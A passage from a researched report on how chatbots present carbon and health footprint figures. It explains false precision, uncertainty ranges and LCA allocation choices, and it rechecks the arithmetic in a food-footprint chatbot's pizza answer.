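# Footprint figures in chatbot answers: false precision, overconfidence and what ranges, sources and caveats do for lay readers

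## What a footprint figure is and why a chatbot can make it look too exact

A footprint figure is a number that sums up the environmental or health impact of a product, activity or habit. Product labels and online calculators have carried such figures for years, and people can now ask chatbots for them too. Suppose someone asks how much carbon a plate of pasta with tomato sauce and parmesan emits, and the chatbot answers "1.37 kg CO2e", an invented figure in a familiar form. The answer has two decimals but no indication of how far off it might be. How far someone can trust the second decimal depends on what a footprint is and how the model produced the number.

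### What goes into the number

CO2e stands for carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that lets analysts add up the different greenhouse gases released by food production, including methane from cattle and rice fields. The *Annex I Glossary* from the IPCC, the United Nations' panel of climate scientists, defines it as the amount of CO2 that would have the same effect on a chosen measure of climate change over a chosen period. The usual conversion rate is the global warming potential, which compares the warming influence of a kilogram of gas with that of a kilogram of CO2, normally over 100 years. The UK Government's *2026 Government greenhouse gas conversion factors for company reporting* (2026) counts a kilogram of methane as 28 kg of CO2 and a kilogram of nitrous oxide as 265 kg. Those rates date from 2014, and newer ones exist. The unit itself therefore depends on a convention, and the IPCC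 warns that equal CO2e does not mean an equal effect on every measure of climate change.

The emissions of a plate of pasta are estimated rather than measured directly. The standard method is life cycle assessment (LCA), which adds up a product's impacts from raw materials onward. An analyst first sets the system boundary, which determines the stages and side effects the footprint counts. A "cradle-to-grave" boundary runs to disposal, while "cradle-to-gate" stops earlier, though sources differ on where. *Carbon Footprint Accounting Driven by Large Language Models and Retrieval-augmented Generation* (2024) uses the term for production and manufacturing. Aslan, Heijungs and Ilievski (2025), in *The Carbon Footprint Wizard*, treat it as another name for farm-to-fork, which leaves out only the end of the product's life. Food databases differ too. Of those Aslan and his colleagues use, the French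 database Agribalyse follows food as far as consumption, and the Big Climate Database also counts indirect land use change, meaning land that farmers elsewhere clear because demand for crops has risen. Two careful sources can therefore give different figures for the same cheese without either having made a mistake.

Once the boundary is in place, the arithmetic is short. An emission factor is the emissions assigned to one unit of something, such as a kilogram of cheese or a kilowatt-hour of electricity. *AutoPCF* (2023), an early attempt to estimate product footprints with language models, gives the formula for each process as activity data times emission factor, which amounts to:

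footprint = quantity × emission factor

At a made-up factor of 10 kg CO2e per kilogram, 0.03 kg of parmesan adds 0.3 kg CO2e. Doing the same calculation for the pasta, the sauce and the cooking energy, then adding the results, gives the plate's footprint. Any uncertainty in the quantities and factors carries over into the total.

Health figures come in less standard forms. Some are personal risks, such as a patient's chance of a heart attack. Others are scores. Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked ChatGPT Health for "a simple score (A-F)" of his cardiovascular health, according to MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* (2026). Nutrition researchers also rate foods in minutes of healthy life gained or lost. *Health and Environmental Impacts of Major Foods Consumed in Regional Food Systems* (Leite, Moura and colleagues, 2025)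 puts a portion of stuffed cookies at −39.69 minutes for Brazilians and a portion of freshwater fish at +17.22.

Those minutes come from the same kind of calculation as a carbon footprint. The researchers multiplied the grams of each dietary component in a portion (sodium, fibre, red meat and so on) by a factor for the disease burden per gram, added the results and converted them to minutes. They assumed that the components act independently and that anything outside their 15 dietary risks has no effect on health. The factors are population averages, so −39.69 does not predict the effect on any particular person. Two decimal places also seem too precise for the health effect of one portion, since a hundredth of a minute is 0.6 seconds. The researchers simulated the uncertainty in their factors and calculated 95% intervals for them, but the abstract, which is probably what most people will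 see, gives the minutes without a range.

### Accuracy, precision and false precision

Measurement scientists distinguish accuracy from precision, although the words are near synonyms in ordinary speech. The international vocabulary of measurement (JCGM, 2012) defines accuracy as the closeness of a measured value to a true value, and precision as the closeness of repeated measurements to one another. A bathroom scale that shows 71.2 kg every morning for someone who weighs 68 kg is precise but inaccurate.

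Under the same vocabulary, a measurement result is generally a value plus an uncertainty, though a bare value is acceptable where the uncertainty is negligible for the purpose. By that standard, answering 1.37 with nothing attached implies that the uncertainty is negligible. The vocabulary also states that a quantity has a set of true values, rather than a single one, when its definition leaves details open. The footprint of "a plate of pasta" is such a quantity, because the phrase doesn't specify the portion, the country or the cooker. Some of the spread in footprint figures therefore comes from the question having several right answers, not from error.

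Estimating the nutrients in a meal is much the same task for a chatbot as estimating a footprint, and studies of nutrient estimates show why one good-looking statistic is not enough. *Accuracy of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek in Carbohydrate Counting* compared four chatbots with clinicians on 124 described meals. Gemini's median was 30.40 g of carbohydrate, almost identical to the clinicians' 30.32 g. On individual meals, though, its 95% limits of agreement with the clinicians ran from about 22 g too low to 18 g too high, against 8 g too low and 7 g too high for ChatGPT. Errors in opposite directions largely cancel over 124 meals, but a person with diabetes who is eating one of those meals is exposed to the full error in its estimate. These limits describe scatter across meals, whereas testing how repeatable a model is requires asking it about the same meal again. *Text-based nutrient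 estimation by large language models* did that with nine models and concluded that neither accuracy nor reproducibility can be inferred from the other.

False precision means presenting a number as more exact than the data support. By the usual scientific convention, a figure without a stated margin is assumed accurate to within half a unit in its last digit, so 1.37 kg implies a value between 1.365 and 1.375 kg. If the data support only a range of 1 to 2 kg, both decimals are false precision.

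False precision is easy to confuse with another fault, stating a wrong number confidently. If the plate's footprint is really about 1.4 kg, an answer of 1.37 kg has more digits than anyone can defend, but it does no harm to a person planning dinner. An answer of "about 5 kg" would be badly wrong even though it is suitably rounded. Fowler's case separates the two faults because it involves a letter grade, which has no decimals. ChatGPT Health gave him an F, and his doctor disagreed, according to the column as reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The faults can also occur together, and extra digits may make a wrong number easier to believe, but only experiments on readers can settle that.

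### Overconfidence, calibration and reliance

Overconfidence, in a model or a reader, is expressing more certainty than accuracy justifies. One answer is rarely enough to show it, because even a cautious source is sometimes wrong. Many answers together can show calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. For example, a model is well calibrated at the 80% level if about eighty of every hundred answers it labels "80% sure" are correct.

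A point estimate is a single number, while a range gives a lower and an upper value between which the true figure is said to lie. The corresponding measure for ranges is coverage, the share of cases in which the range contains the true value. If a chatbot offers 90% ranges and only half of them contain the true value, the ranges are too narrow. So giving a range is not automatically more honest than giving a point estimate. A range of 1.35 to 1.39 kg looks cautious but is almost as exact as a single number. A range of 0.1 to 50 kg would have excellent coverage but be too wide to be useful.

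A caveat is any wording that limits a claim, from "about" to an explicit warning. Whether caveats work depends on what people do after reading them. Reliance means acting on an answer, which is different from saying you trust it, and overreliance means acting on a wrong answer. Someone can say in a survey that chatbots are unreliable and still change their shopping list because of what a chatbot said about beef.

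### What chat hides

A table of emission factors has column headings, units, notes and a date. An online calculator makes the user fill in boxes, which shows what the result depends on. A chatbot's answer leaves out most of this. It usually gives one figure, in sentences that are equally fluent whether the figure comes from an official report or from a guess. That figure depends on a portion size, a country and a system boundary that the person asking did not choose.

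Readers also can't see the method behind a figure. *Eco-Amazon* (2026) used language models to add carbon footprints to e-commerce datasets. Its prompt casts the model as an expert in life cycle analysis, cites several international accounting standards, and instructs it to look first for an official footprint report on the product. If there is none, the model infers a figure from the product's description. Both methods give a result in kilograms of CO2e, so a shopper who saw only that number could not tell which method had produced it. Citing a standard in the prompt also doesn't supply the factory data that an assessment under that standard would need.

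A chatbot can also give a different number when asked the same question again. When Fowler repeated his request, his grade varied between F and B, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Apple Health Integration Flaws Exposed in New Report* (2026). Washington State University's *ChatGPT Fails at Heart Risk Assessment* describes older research with thousands of simulated chest-pain patients, in which ChatGPT returned different risk levels for identical data. *Toward Robust AI-Assisted Dietary Assessment for Diabetes Self-Management* tested this more systematically, submitting each meal photograph 60 times to GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. The carbohydrate estimates for a single photograph varied, and photographing the same meal from another angle or with the dishes rearranged could also shift the average. A user who asks once doesn't see this variation, and researchers often miss it too. According to *Internal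 Consistency Does Not Validate an LLM-Assisted Nutrition Pipeline*, published evaluations of such tools have mostly queried the model once per item.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains where the variation comes from. A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A different draw can mean a different digit. Answers can still vary when the "temperature" is set to zero, which makes the software always take the most probable token. The server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order slightly affects the result, which can change which of two almost equally probable tokens is chosen.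 The footprint figure for the pasta can therefore depend a little on how busy the service is.

### Three ways to obtain a number

A chatbot can give a figure from memory, look it up in a database or document, or calculate it. The reply may look the same in all three cases, but the likely errors differ.

A chatbot that answers from memory generates the figure from patterns it learned in training, without looking anything up. Aslan and colleagues note that models often lack the information and may "hallucinate", or produce a plausible answer that has no basis. Even a factor reproduced to the last decimal can be out of date. *2026 Government Greenhouse Gas Conversion Factors For Company Reporting* (Bert, Bahou and Robertson, 2026) lists the major changes since the 2025 edition of the UK's official factors. The factor for grid electricity fell by 26%, with 6 to 7 percentage points of that coming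 from changes and corrections to the method. The factor for international rail rose by about 155%, because the old one used pre-pandemic data.

With retrieval, software searches a collection of documents or data and passes the results to the model. *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (2025) favours this approach for life cycle work, with models relying on vetted sources instead of acting as "free-form oracles". Retrieval gives the figure a traceable origin, provided the search has found the right entry. But "beef" in a recipe may match several products in a database, and a French value may have to stand in for a Danish one.

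Calculation means that the model, or a program it calls, multiplies quantities by emission factors and adds the results. The arithmetic can be correct while the inputs are uncertain, because somebody has to decide, for example, how many grams there are in a handful of spinach. Working step by step does not guarantee a better result. *PCFBench* (2026) tested eight frontier models on product carbon footprints. When the strongest models estimated a product's total directly, they came within a factor of two of the declared total for 77% of products. When models built the footprint up in steps, the rate dropped to between 37% and 58%. Part of the reason may be that mistakes can cancel out unseen within a total. A factor of two is also a wide margin. If the declared value were 1.37 kg, any answer from about 0.7 to 2.7 kg would have passed.

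Real systems mix the routes. In the Carbon Footprint Wizard, a recipe chatbot built by Aslan and colleagues, a language model converts the ingredients into grams, a search proposes matching products from three databases, and the user selects the right ones. The model then adds up the retrieved values, estimates the energy for cooking, and reports a minimum, a maximum and an average. This is far more transparent than a single figure such as 1.37, but the range reflects disagreement between databases. Where only one database has an entry for an ingredient, its range shrinks to a single value, even though the ingredient's footprint is no more certain.

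### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence can help show how much to trust such numbers and how people interpret them. Calculation can trace known uncertainties through the formula to show how many digits a footprint figure could justify at most, without involving a chatbot. Case reports like Fowler's show that a failure can happen, but not how often it does. Comparing published estimates of the same quantity, such as the energy used by a single AI prompt, shows how much informed sources differ, though close agreement may only mean that they used the same data. Benchmark tests give a model many questions with reference answers, so they can measure accuracy, calibration and coverage, but for footprints the reference answer is itself an estimate.

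Experiments on readers randomly assign people to see exact digits, ranges or hedging words, so they can show whether the wording changed how people responded. Experiments with chatbot answers test sources, explanations and warnings in the same way. Observing real use can show how often people question or check an answer, but usually not why. No experiment seems to have given lay users footprint answers from a chatbot with and without a range, so predictions about a range's effect there have to be based on studies of other kinds of numbers and questions.

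## Calculation: how much precision a footprint estimate can support

Anyone who knows roughly how uncertain a footprint figure's inputs are can work out on a pocket calculator how many digits the figure can support. In an invented example, a portion of food weighs 0.3 kg and its emission factor is 10 kg CO2e per kilogram, so the best estimate of its footprint is 3 kg CO2e. The cook guessed the weight, and such guesses are accurate to within a factor of 1.3. The true weight is therefore between 0.3 ÷ 1.3 and 0.3 × 1.3, or about 0.23 and 0.39 kg, in 95 cases out of 100. The emission factor is accurate to within a factor of 2, so its 95% range is 5 to 20 kg CO2e per kilogram.

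### Multiplying uncertain numbers

Giving uncertainty as a factor, rather than as plus or minus some amount, suits a lognormal distribution. Under that distribution the true value is as likely to be more than double the estimate as less than half of it. The logarithm of a lognormal quantity follows the ordinary bell curve, which makes the arithmetic easy. *Propagation of Uncertainty in Risk Analysis and Safety Integrity Level Composition* (2015), a paper on industrial safety, uses the fact that the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its parts. The errors in the logarithms therefore add, and if they are independent they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. An appendix to *Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science* (2017) derives that rule for normal distributions. For the portion of food, it gives:

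ln 1.3 = 0.262 and ln 2 = 0.693

√(0.262² + 0.693²) = 0.741

e^0.741 ≈ 2.1

The footprint is therefore accurate to within a factor of about 2.1. Dividing and multiplying 3 kg by 2.1 gives a 95% range of about 1.4 to 6.3 kg. Multiplying the two factors would give 2.6 and a range of 1.2 to 7.8 kg, but that assumes both inputs are off in the same direction by their full margins. Independent errors often partly cancel. For example, the cook may overestimate the weight of a food whose emission factor is too low.

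Squaring also gives the larger error most of the influence. In this example, the emission factor accounts for about 87% of the combined squared error. If the cook weighed the portion on an accurate scale, the range would narrow only to 1.5 to 6 kg. A chatbot that asks for the exact number of grams is therefore improving the input that matters least, and the extra precision doesn't justify adding a decimal to its answer.

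### How many digits that leaves

An answer of "3 kg" implies a value between 2.5 and 3.5 kg under the half-a-unit convention. The lognormal distribution gives the probability that the true footprint falls within the range implied by each way of writing the answer.

| Answer | Implied range | Chance that the true value is inside |
|---|---|---|
| 3 kg | 2.5 to 3.5 kg | about 34% |
| 3.0 kg | 2.95 to 3.05 kg | about 3.5% |
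| 3.00 kg | 2.995 to 3.005 kg | about 0.35% |

Even one significant digit is generous here, since the data support something like "about 3 kg, probably between 1.5 and 6". Writing "3.0" would be justified at the 95% level only if the combined uncertainty were under 2%. Changes and corrections to the method alone moved the official UK factor for grid electricity by more than that in a single year.

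There is also some doubt about what the decimals would refer to. A lognormal distribution is lopsided, so it has several defensible centres. In the example the median is 3 kg, the average is 3.2 kg and the single most likely value is 2.6 kg. Someone who insists on a decimal has to say which of these it belongs to. (None of this is a reason to round halfway through a calculation. Analysts keep spare digits until the end so that rounding errors don't pile up, and software can do the same and still print "about 3 kg".)

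A stated uncertainty range can also be too narrow. *Textile IR* (2026), a proposal for fashion design software, criticises tools that show a designer a bare "12.3 kg CO2e" and offers 12.3 ± 3.2 as the honest alternative, labelled as a 95% interval. The 3.2 comes from three stages of calculation, each with an illustrative standard deviation of 15%, which combine to √3 × 15%, or 26%. But that makes 3.2 one standard deviation, and a range of ± one standard deviation covers only about 68% of cases under a bell curve. A 95% interval would be almost twice as wide, roughly 12 ± 6 kg.

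### Adding extremes or running a simulation

Most meals have several ingredients, so calculating their footprint takes addition as well as multiplication. The easiest way to get a range is to add up all the minima and then all the maxima. The Carbon Footprint Wizard's pizza calculation also ends in a minimum and a maximum. Suppose a plate has four ingredients, each contributing 0.5 ± 0.2 kg CO2e (again an invented 95% range, this time with an ordinary bell curve). Adding the extremes gives 1.2 to 2.8 kg, which assumes that all four ingredients are at the bottom of their ranges at once, or all at the top. If the errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is √4 × 0.2 = 0.4 kg, and the 95% range is only 1.6 to 2.4 kg. The true total would then fall outside the wider range for fewer than one plate in ten thousand, so that range is far more cautious than the ingredient ranges used to calculate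 it.

Monte Carlo simulation solves the same problem without a formula. A computer draws a random value for each input from its assumed distribution, calculates the footprint and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the range. For the portion of food, the range would again be about 1.4 to 6.3 kg, but the method also works for long supply chains and oddly shaped distributions. *UNCASExt* (2026), a framework for assessing whether products are sustainable in absolute terms, adopts Monte Carlo simulation partly because LCA practitioners already use it widely. The framework includes a convergence test, which checks that there are enough runs for summary figures such as the median to settle down, but not whether the assumed distributions were right.

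Those distributions often rest on judgement. *All LCA models are wrong. Are some of them useful?* (Corlay, Pelcat and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual substitute for measurements, known as the pedigree matrix. An expert scores each piece of data for reliability, for completeness, and for how well its date, region and technology match the product. A table converts the scores into uncertainty factors, which are then used to define a distribution, usually lognormal. *Assessment of the environmental impacts of the Cherenkov Telescope Array Mid-Sized Telescope* (2024), for example, starts from a factor of 1.05 for energy, materials and manufacturing and a factor of 2 for transport, then combines these with further factors for data quality. So the factor of 2 in the invented example isn't excessive. But, as Corlay and colleagues stress, the matrix is itself a model with errors, and even ecoinvent,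 whose LCA database uses it, acknowledges that it needs more checking against real data.

Both methods can therefore give the wrong range. Adding the extremes gives too wide a range when there are many independent inputs, and too narrow a range when the "minimum" and "maximum" are the lowest and highest of only two or three published values, since the truth may lie outside them. When Monte Carlo gives the wrong range, it tends to be too narrow, because the simplest version treats every error as independent. If the footprints of all four ingredients on the plate come from a database that leaves out the same processing stage for each, all four are too low. When errors of this size are fully shared, the correct range is 1.2 to 2.8 kg, the same range that adding the extremes gave.

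### Why a comparison can be firmer than either number

Errors that inputs share make a total less certain but can make a comparison more certain. Suppose two electric heaters run on the same grid for an evening, and the best estimates of their footprints are 3 kg and 1 kg CO2e. As before, each heater's electricity use is known to within a factor of 1.3 and the emission factor for electricity to within a factor of 2. Taken separately, the first heater's range is 1.4 to 6.3 kg and the second's is about 0.5 to 2.1 kg. An error in the emission factor would change both footprints by the same proportion, so it can't affect which heater is worse, but a reader who sees that the ranges overlap might conclude that nobody can tell.

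But both figures use the same emission factor. If it is 40% too high, both footprints are 40% too high, and the error cancels when one is divided by the other. Only the two errors in electricity use remain. They combine to √(0.262² + 0.262²) = 0.371, which corresponds to a factor of 1.45, so the first heater's footprint is about 2.1 to 4.3 times the second's. "Roughly two to four times as much" is a firm and useful answer, even though neither footprint is known to within a factor of two.

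If the two products have nothing in common and their emission factors come from separate studies in different countries, all four errors count. The combined factor is then about 2.85, and the ratio could be anywhere from about 1.05 to 8.6. There is still about a 98% chance that the first product has the larger footprint, but "three times as much" is now only a rough estimate. Someone comparing two footprints therefore needs to know whether the figures came from the same source and method. A chatbot that gives the figures in two separate replies may have used a different database or system boundary for each, in which case little or none of the error cancels.

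LCA specialists disagree about how much to rely on comparisons. *Controversy and consensus* (Woods-Robinson, Abeynayaka and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops about LCA for technologies that are not yet on the market. Supporters of comparison argued that relative differences can be meaningful even when uncertainty is high. Opponents answered that datasets of unequal quality make comparisons misleading, and that an analyst can make the same technology look beneficial or harmful by choosing what to compare it with. The heater example fits both positions, because the reliability of the comparison depends on how much error the two estimates share.

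### Uncertainty that no distribution captures

Every error so far comes from not knowing a number well enough, which specialists call parameter uncertainty. Corlay and colleagues distinguish this from model uncertainty, which comes from choices of method, and note that varying the inputs at random cannot always account for model uncertainty. A simulation that uses one system boundary gives the spread of answers for that boundary only.

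Biofuels are the classic case. *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* illustrates the lack of a ground truth in LCA with estimates of bioenergy emissions that run from −56 to 163 g CO2e per megajoule, depending on system boundaries and assumptions about soil. It cites *Challenge clusters facing LCA in environmental decision-making* (McManus, Taylor and colleagues, 2015), which took the range from a statistical meta-analysis by Menten and colleagues. "Bioenergy" is too broad a label, because McManus and colleagues give the range for average direct emissions in studies of one fuel, ethanol made from fibrous plant material. They link the spread to cultivation, crop yields and soil carbon as well as differences in feedstock, so real differences between crops and farms explain part of it, but the range is still very wide. They describe a value of nearly 120 g as about 30%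 worse than petrol, which puts petrol at around 92 g. The published averages therefore run from a net removal of greenhouse gases to well over one and a half times the emissions of petrol.

The choice of method alone can change a footprint estimate. Many processes yield more than one product, as a dairy cow provides both milk and beef, and an allocation rule divides the emissions among them. McManus and colleagues cite an analysis of British wheat ethanol that got 51, 64 or 68 g per megajoule, depending on whether the analysts allocated emissions by energy content, allocated them by economic value or credited the co-products for what they replace. The highest result is a third above the lowest for the same fuel, produced in the same way.

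Luo (2010), in *Biomass refining for sustainable development*, found that whether ethanol from corn stover, the stalks and leaves left after harvest, is better for the climate than petrol depends on how the farm's impacts are divided between corn and stover. A field yields about as much stover as corn by weight, and Luo assumes that farmers collect 60% of the stover. Allocation by weight therefore assigns stover 0.6 ÷ 1.6, or 37.5%, of the impacts. Allocation by value assigns it only 11.8%, because stover costs $0.033 a kilogram and corn costs $0.148. Ethanol is better for the climate than petrol under allocation by weight or energy, but worse under allocation by value. This is because stover's share includes both fertiliser emissions and a credit for the CO2 that growing plants absorb. The credit is larger in this case, so a smaller share raises the ethanol's footprint. A third approach,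 which widens the system to include the corn used as food and feed, gave negative results for every fuel option.

Better data can't settle which allocation rule to use, because the rules divide the same data differently. Averaging the results doesn't help either, because the average wouldn't correspond to any question that anyone had asked. Statistical corrections for ranges that are too narrow also fail, because they have to be fitted to true values, and the dispute is over what counts as the true value. *Policy implications of allocation methods in the life cycle analysis*, a study of plants that make ethanol from both corn and stover, found that the choice of rule can strongly influence whether a fuel qualifies under US federal regulations and how it scores under California's. The most a chatbot can honestly do is name the rule behind its figure and mention when another common rule would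 reverse the conclusion.

A wide range does not prevent this sort of error. Corlay and colleagues give the example of the popular claim that an email emits 4 to 50 g of CO2. The estimate mixed the fixed energy use of devices, data centres and networks, most of which would be running anyway, with the extra energy needed to send one more message. For an email without an attachment, that extra amount is usually orders of magnitude smaller. Mike Berners-Lee, whose 2010 book was the source of the estimates, wrote on Twitter in 2020 that the footprint of sending an email is trivial and that the British government seemed to have misused a press release drawing on his old figures. The top of the range was more than twelve times the bottom, but the claim still misled people because they took an average share of the whole system's footprint for the effect of sending one email.

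### What specialists advise and what the standards require

The profession has not agreed on how to present all this. When the network behind Woods-Robinson and colleagues' paper polled conference audiences, the votes split almost evenly on all six of its debate questions, including whether LCA of emerging technologies requires sophisticated uncertainty assessment, such as Monte Carlo simulation.

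The case for simulation is that a single figure suggests a certainty nobody has. Even a distribution built on somewhat arbitrary assumptions shows that the result could vary, and it gives tighter and more realistic bounds than setting every input to its best or worst value. On this argument, analysts should not present a number alone unless they would defend it as a best guess. The objection is that when data are missing, the uncertainty is as poorly known as the footprint itself, and a smooth probability curve can then inspire more confidence than the point estimate it replaced. Simulation also deals with known gaps in the inputs, while for new technologies the bigger unknowns are often what the product will be used for and how it will be made. On this view, simple upper and lower bounds or a clearly qualified point estimate may serve the reader better.

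For products that barely exist yet, the objectors seem to have the stronger argument. A calculated range should be more informative for cheese or electricity, where production is established and data are plentiful, but it still won't account for the choice of boundary.

Both sides agreed that analysts, whatever their method, should concentrate on what drives the impact rather than on the absolute figure. They should also state the study's limits in plain language and tie conclusions to their conditions, in the form "X is true only if Y". For the invented portion of food, that would mean telling the reader that most of the uncertainty comes from how the food was produced and hardly any from the weight of the serving. *UNCASExt* includes a formal version of this step, a sensitivity analysis that measures how much each source of uncertainty contributes to the variation in the result. The advice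 is sensible, but it comes from specialists' experience and discussion, mostly in North America, rather than from tests of what lay readers understand.

The international standards for LCA, ISO 14040 and 14044, leave analysts wide discretion over data, assumptions and how they assess uncertainty. ISO 14040 states that "there is no single method for conducting LCA." According to Woods-Robinson and colleagues, the standards call for uncertainty and sensitivity analysis when an organisation makes an LCA comparison public, and they require expert review of comparative claims made to the public. These explicit requirements cover claims that one product is better than another, so they don't apply to a lone figure such as "3 kg CO2e per portion".

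Compliance is therefore weak evidence that two figures are comparable. McManus and colleagues judged it virtually impossible to compare biofuel studies with confidence, even though the methods they reviewed all complied with the ISO standards. They also cite a test of two biofuel emissions calculators in which a producer could improve a fuel's result by 20 to 35% just by choosing the more favourable tool. According to Corlay and colleagues, organisations often publish impact results without the underlying inventory or models, so readers often lack much of the information they would need to notice such differences.

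## Case reports: a food-footprint chatbot and a heart-health grade

Aslan and colleagues published the code and prompts of the Carbon Footprint Wizard, along with intermediate output from a worked example, a vegetarian pizza. Anyone can therefore trace a footprint figure from the user's question to the chatbot's answer and redo the sums. The paper has no user study, and it has no accuracy test because nobody knows a meal's true footprint. But the developers chose the pizza example themselves to show that the tool works, so the faults in it can't be blamed on an outsider choosing a bad case.

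### From a handful of mozzarella to 122 emails

The recipe gives weights for the dough (200 g) and the tomato sauce (100 g) but not for the toppings, which are half a red onion, some olives, a little oregano and "a handful" of mozzarella. The user chooses the Netherlands as the country.

The Wizard works in four steps. In the first, a language model converts the recipe's ingredients into weights. It estimates the handful of mozzarella at 75 g, the half onion at 70 g, the olives at 30 g and the oregano at 5 g. The prompt requires only a "reasonable" weight based on typical measurements. It also permits treating millilitres as grams, which works for water but overstates the weight of oil by nearly a tenth.

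In the second step, another model converts each ingredient's name into a list of numbers, with similar lists for words of similar meaning. The software compares this list with the product names in three databases and offers up to three candidates from each. BONSAI has 411 food products and aims at global coverage, Agribalyse has 2,616 French ones, and the Big Climate Database has 540 for five European countries. The user then ticks the products that fit. This check is useful because the search also proposed tapenade for the olives and a cream sauce with herbs for the oregano. An asterisk marks any product that has no data for the chosen country. If the user finds no match for an ingredient, the tool returns no result for it, so the ingredient presumably adds nothing to the total.

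The third step is an ordinary database query, which retrieves the footprint of each ticked product and scales it to the weight in the recipe. In the fourth step, the language model receives these values as text and, in a single pass, finds a minimum and maximum for each ingredient, adds them up, decides whether the dish needs cooking, converts the total into equivalent everyday activities and writes the answer.

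For the pizza, that answer was 0.14 to 0.84 kg CO2e, with an average of 0.49 kg. The Wizard equated this to about 122 emails, two hours of television or 1.4 miles in a Fiat 500. The unrounded range was 0.13942 to 0.84032 kg, given to a hundredth of a gram even though the cheese was measured by the handful.

The 122 emails come from dividing 0.49 kg by 4 g per email. Converting the whole range at the same rate gives 35 to 210 emails. So the tool calculated a sixfold range and then dropped it from the one line that a user is perhaps most likely to repeat to someone else. (Whether everyday comparisons help readers at all is a matter for experiments.)

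The 0.49 kg figure is the midpoint between the sum of the lowest values and the sum of the highest, so it is not necessarily a best estimate either. When two databases disagree, the true value may be close to one of them and far from the middle. The central value also depends on the distribution assumed. Under the lognormal distribution, it is √(0.14 × 0.84), or 0.34 kg, which would be about 86 emails.

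The email is also an unreliable unit. The Wizard's list of everyday activities gives an email's footprint as 4 g, the figure in Mike Berners-Lee's 2010 book, but he has since called the footprint of sending an email trivial. If one more email adds only a hundredth of 4 g, the pizza's footprint equals that of about 12,000 emails. The list also gives "hand washing dishes" as 8 kg CO2e, sixteen times the figure for the pizza, without saying how many dishes or how much hot water.

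### Redoing the sum

The appendix of the paper prints the Wizard's values for each ingredient, so it is easy to check the total.

| Ingredient | Low, kg CO2e | High, kg CO2e |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza base, 200 g | 0.0331 | 0.241 |
| Tomato sauce, 100 g | 0.0159 | 0.0159 |
| Mozzarella, 75 g | 0.0338 | 0.486 |
| Red onion, 70 g | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| Olives, 30 g | 0.056 | 0.0595 |
| Oregano, 5 g | 0.00232 | 0.00232 |
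| Correct sum | 0.194 | 0.858 |
| Total in the Wizard's answer | 0.139 | 0.840 |

The low end of the answer is 28% too low and the high end 2% too low. No single missing ingredient explains either gap. The correct midpoint is 0.53 kg. The pie chart accompanying the answer gives mozzarella 49% of the footprint and the pizza base 26%, which are the right shares of 0.53 kg but not of 0.49 kg. Plotting software probably calculated the percentages, while the language model wrote the total. A language model produces a sum digit by digit as text unless it has a calculator or can run code, and this one had neither.

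Another printed answer for the pizza is worse. It has 50 g of mozzarella instead of 75 g, lists the pizza base twice and gives some ingredients ranges of zero width, such as 0.0391 to 0.0391 kg. Its total is 0.272 to 0.272 kg, or 68 emails, but its listed ingredients add up to about 0.23 to 0.53 kg, and its own estimate for baking raises that to about 0.33 to 0.73 kg. The stated total is therefore below the range its own numbers imply, although removing the duplicate base would lower that range. Users can tick several products per ingredient, so the model may have counted two matches for one base as two bases.

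Aslan and colleagues set the model's temperature to zero so that it would give the same output each time. But the two answers might come from different versions of the tool, or the user might have ticked different options, so they aren't a clean test of repeatability. They do show how much a reader's impression can depend on which answer appears, since one gives 122 emails with a wide range and the other gives 68 with no range.

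The two answers also differ on cooking. The first lists it as 0 kg on the grounds that the pizza needs no cooking, an error the developers themselves report. The second includes an estimate of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 kg for baking. Adding that to the corrected sum for the first answer gives about 0.3 to 1.1 kg.

The chatbot used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that is now well out of date. Aslan and colleagues blame the faults partly on giving it too many tasks at once, and they suggest splitting the work between separate calls, with larger models for the hardest parts. A current model would probably add six numbers correctly and include the oven, but a few lines of ordinary code would be a cheaper and more reliable way to do the addition.

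The zero-width ranges come from the prompt, so a better model would not fix them. When only one database has a value, the prompt instructs the model to use it as both the minimum and the maximum, which is why tomato sauce, onion and oregano each have a single value in the first answer. If a second database differed on the sauce as much as the two databases differ on the dough, the sauce's maximum would be about 0.1 kg instead of 0.016 kg. The Wizard also retrieves a data quality rating with each French value, which could have indicated some uncertainty, but the prescribed answer format has no place for it.

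Nearly all of the pizza's range comes from disagreement between the databases. For 200 g of dough, Agribalyse gives 0.0391 kg and the Big Climate Database gives 0.241 kg, about six times as much. The answer's low value is 0.0331 kg, which may be a miscopied digit or the figure for another pizza base. For mozzarella, the databases differ by a factor of 14, whereas uncertainty about whether a handful is 50 g or 75 g contributes a factor of only 1.5.

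Aslan and colleagues attribute the wide ranges partly to differences in system boundaries and in how the databases treat life cycle stages. These differences can't explain much of the gap for dough. Indirect land use change, which only the Big Climate Database counts, accounts for 0.011 kg of the 0.2 kg gap. Agribalyse covers an extra stage, consumption, which should make its figure higher. The big difference is in farming, which contributes 0.174 kg in one database and 0.00267 kg in the other, a ratio of 65. The six stages listed for the French value add up to only about 20% of its total.

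The low value for mozzarella also looks odd. It works out at 0.45 kg CO2e per kilogram, which is very little for a food that takes several litres of milk to make. A fault in how the tool reads or scales the French data therefore seems at least as likely as a real difference between sources. If there is such a fault, the bottom of the range is an error, and the pizza's footprint is probably near the top, or above it once the oven is included. The range looks cautious, but its width wouldn't then reflect real uncertainty about the footprint.

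Even so, unlike a general chatbot answering from memory, the Wizard asks the user to confirm what each ingredient is, notes beside each one which country the data came from, and gives a range before the average. A reader can find the faults above by checking those notes and ranges, but could not have checked an answer of "0.49 kg" alone.

### A heart-health grade that moved

Fowler, the Washington Post columnist, could judge ChatGPT Health only by its answers when he tested it. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) had announced the product on 7 January as a separate area of ChatGPT that could connect to a person's health data and apps. His column followed on 26 January, according to KFF Health News' *Viewpoints* digest, which lists it among opinion pieces.

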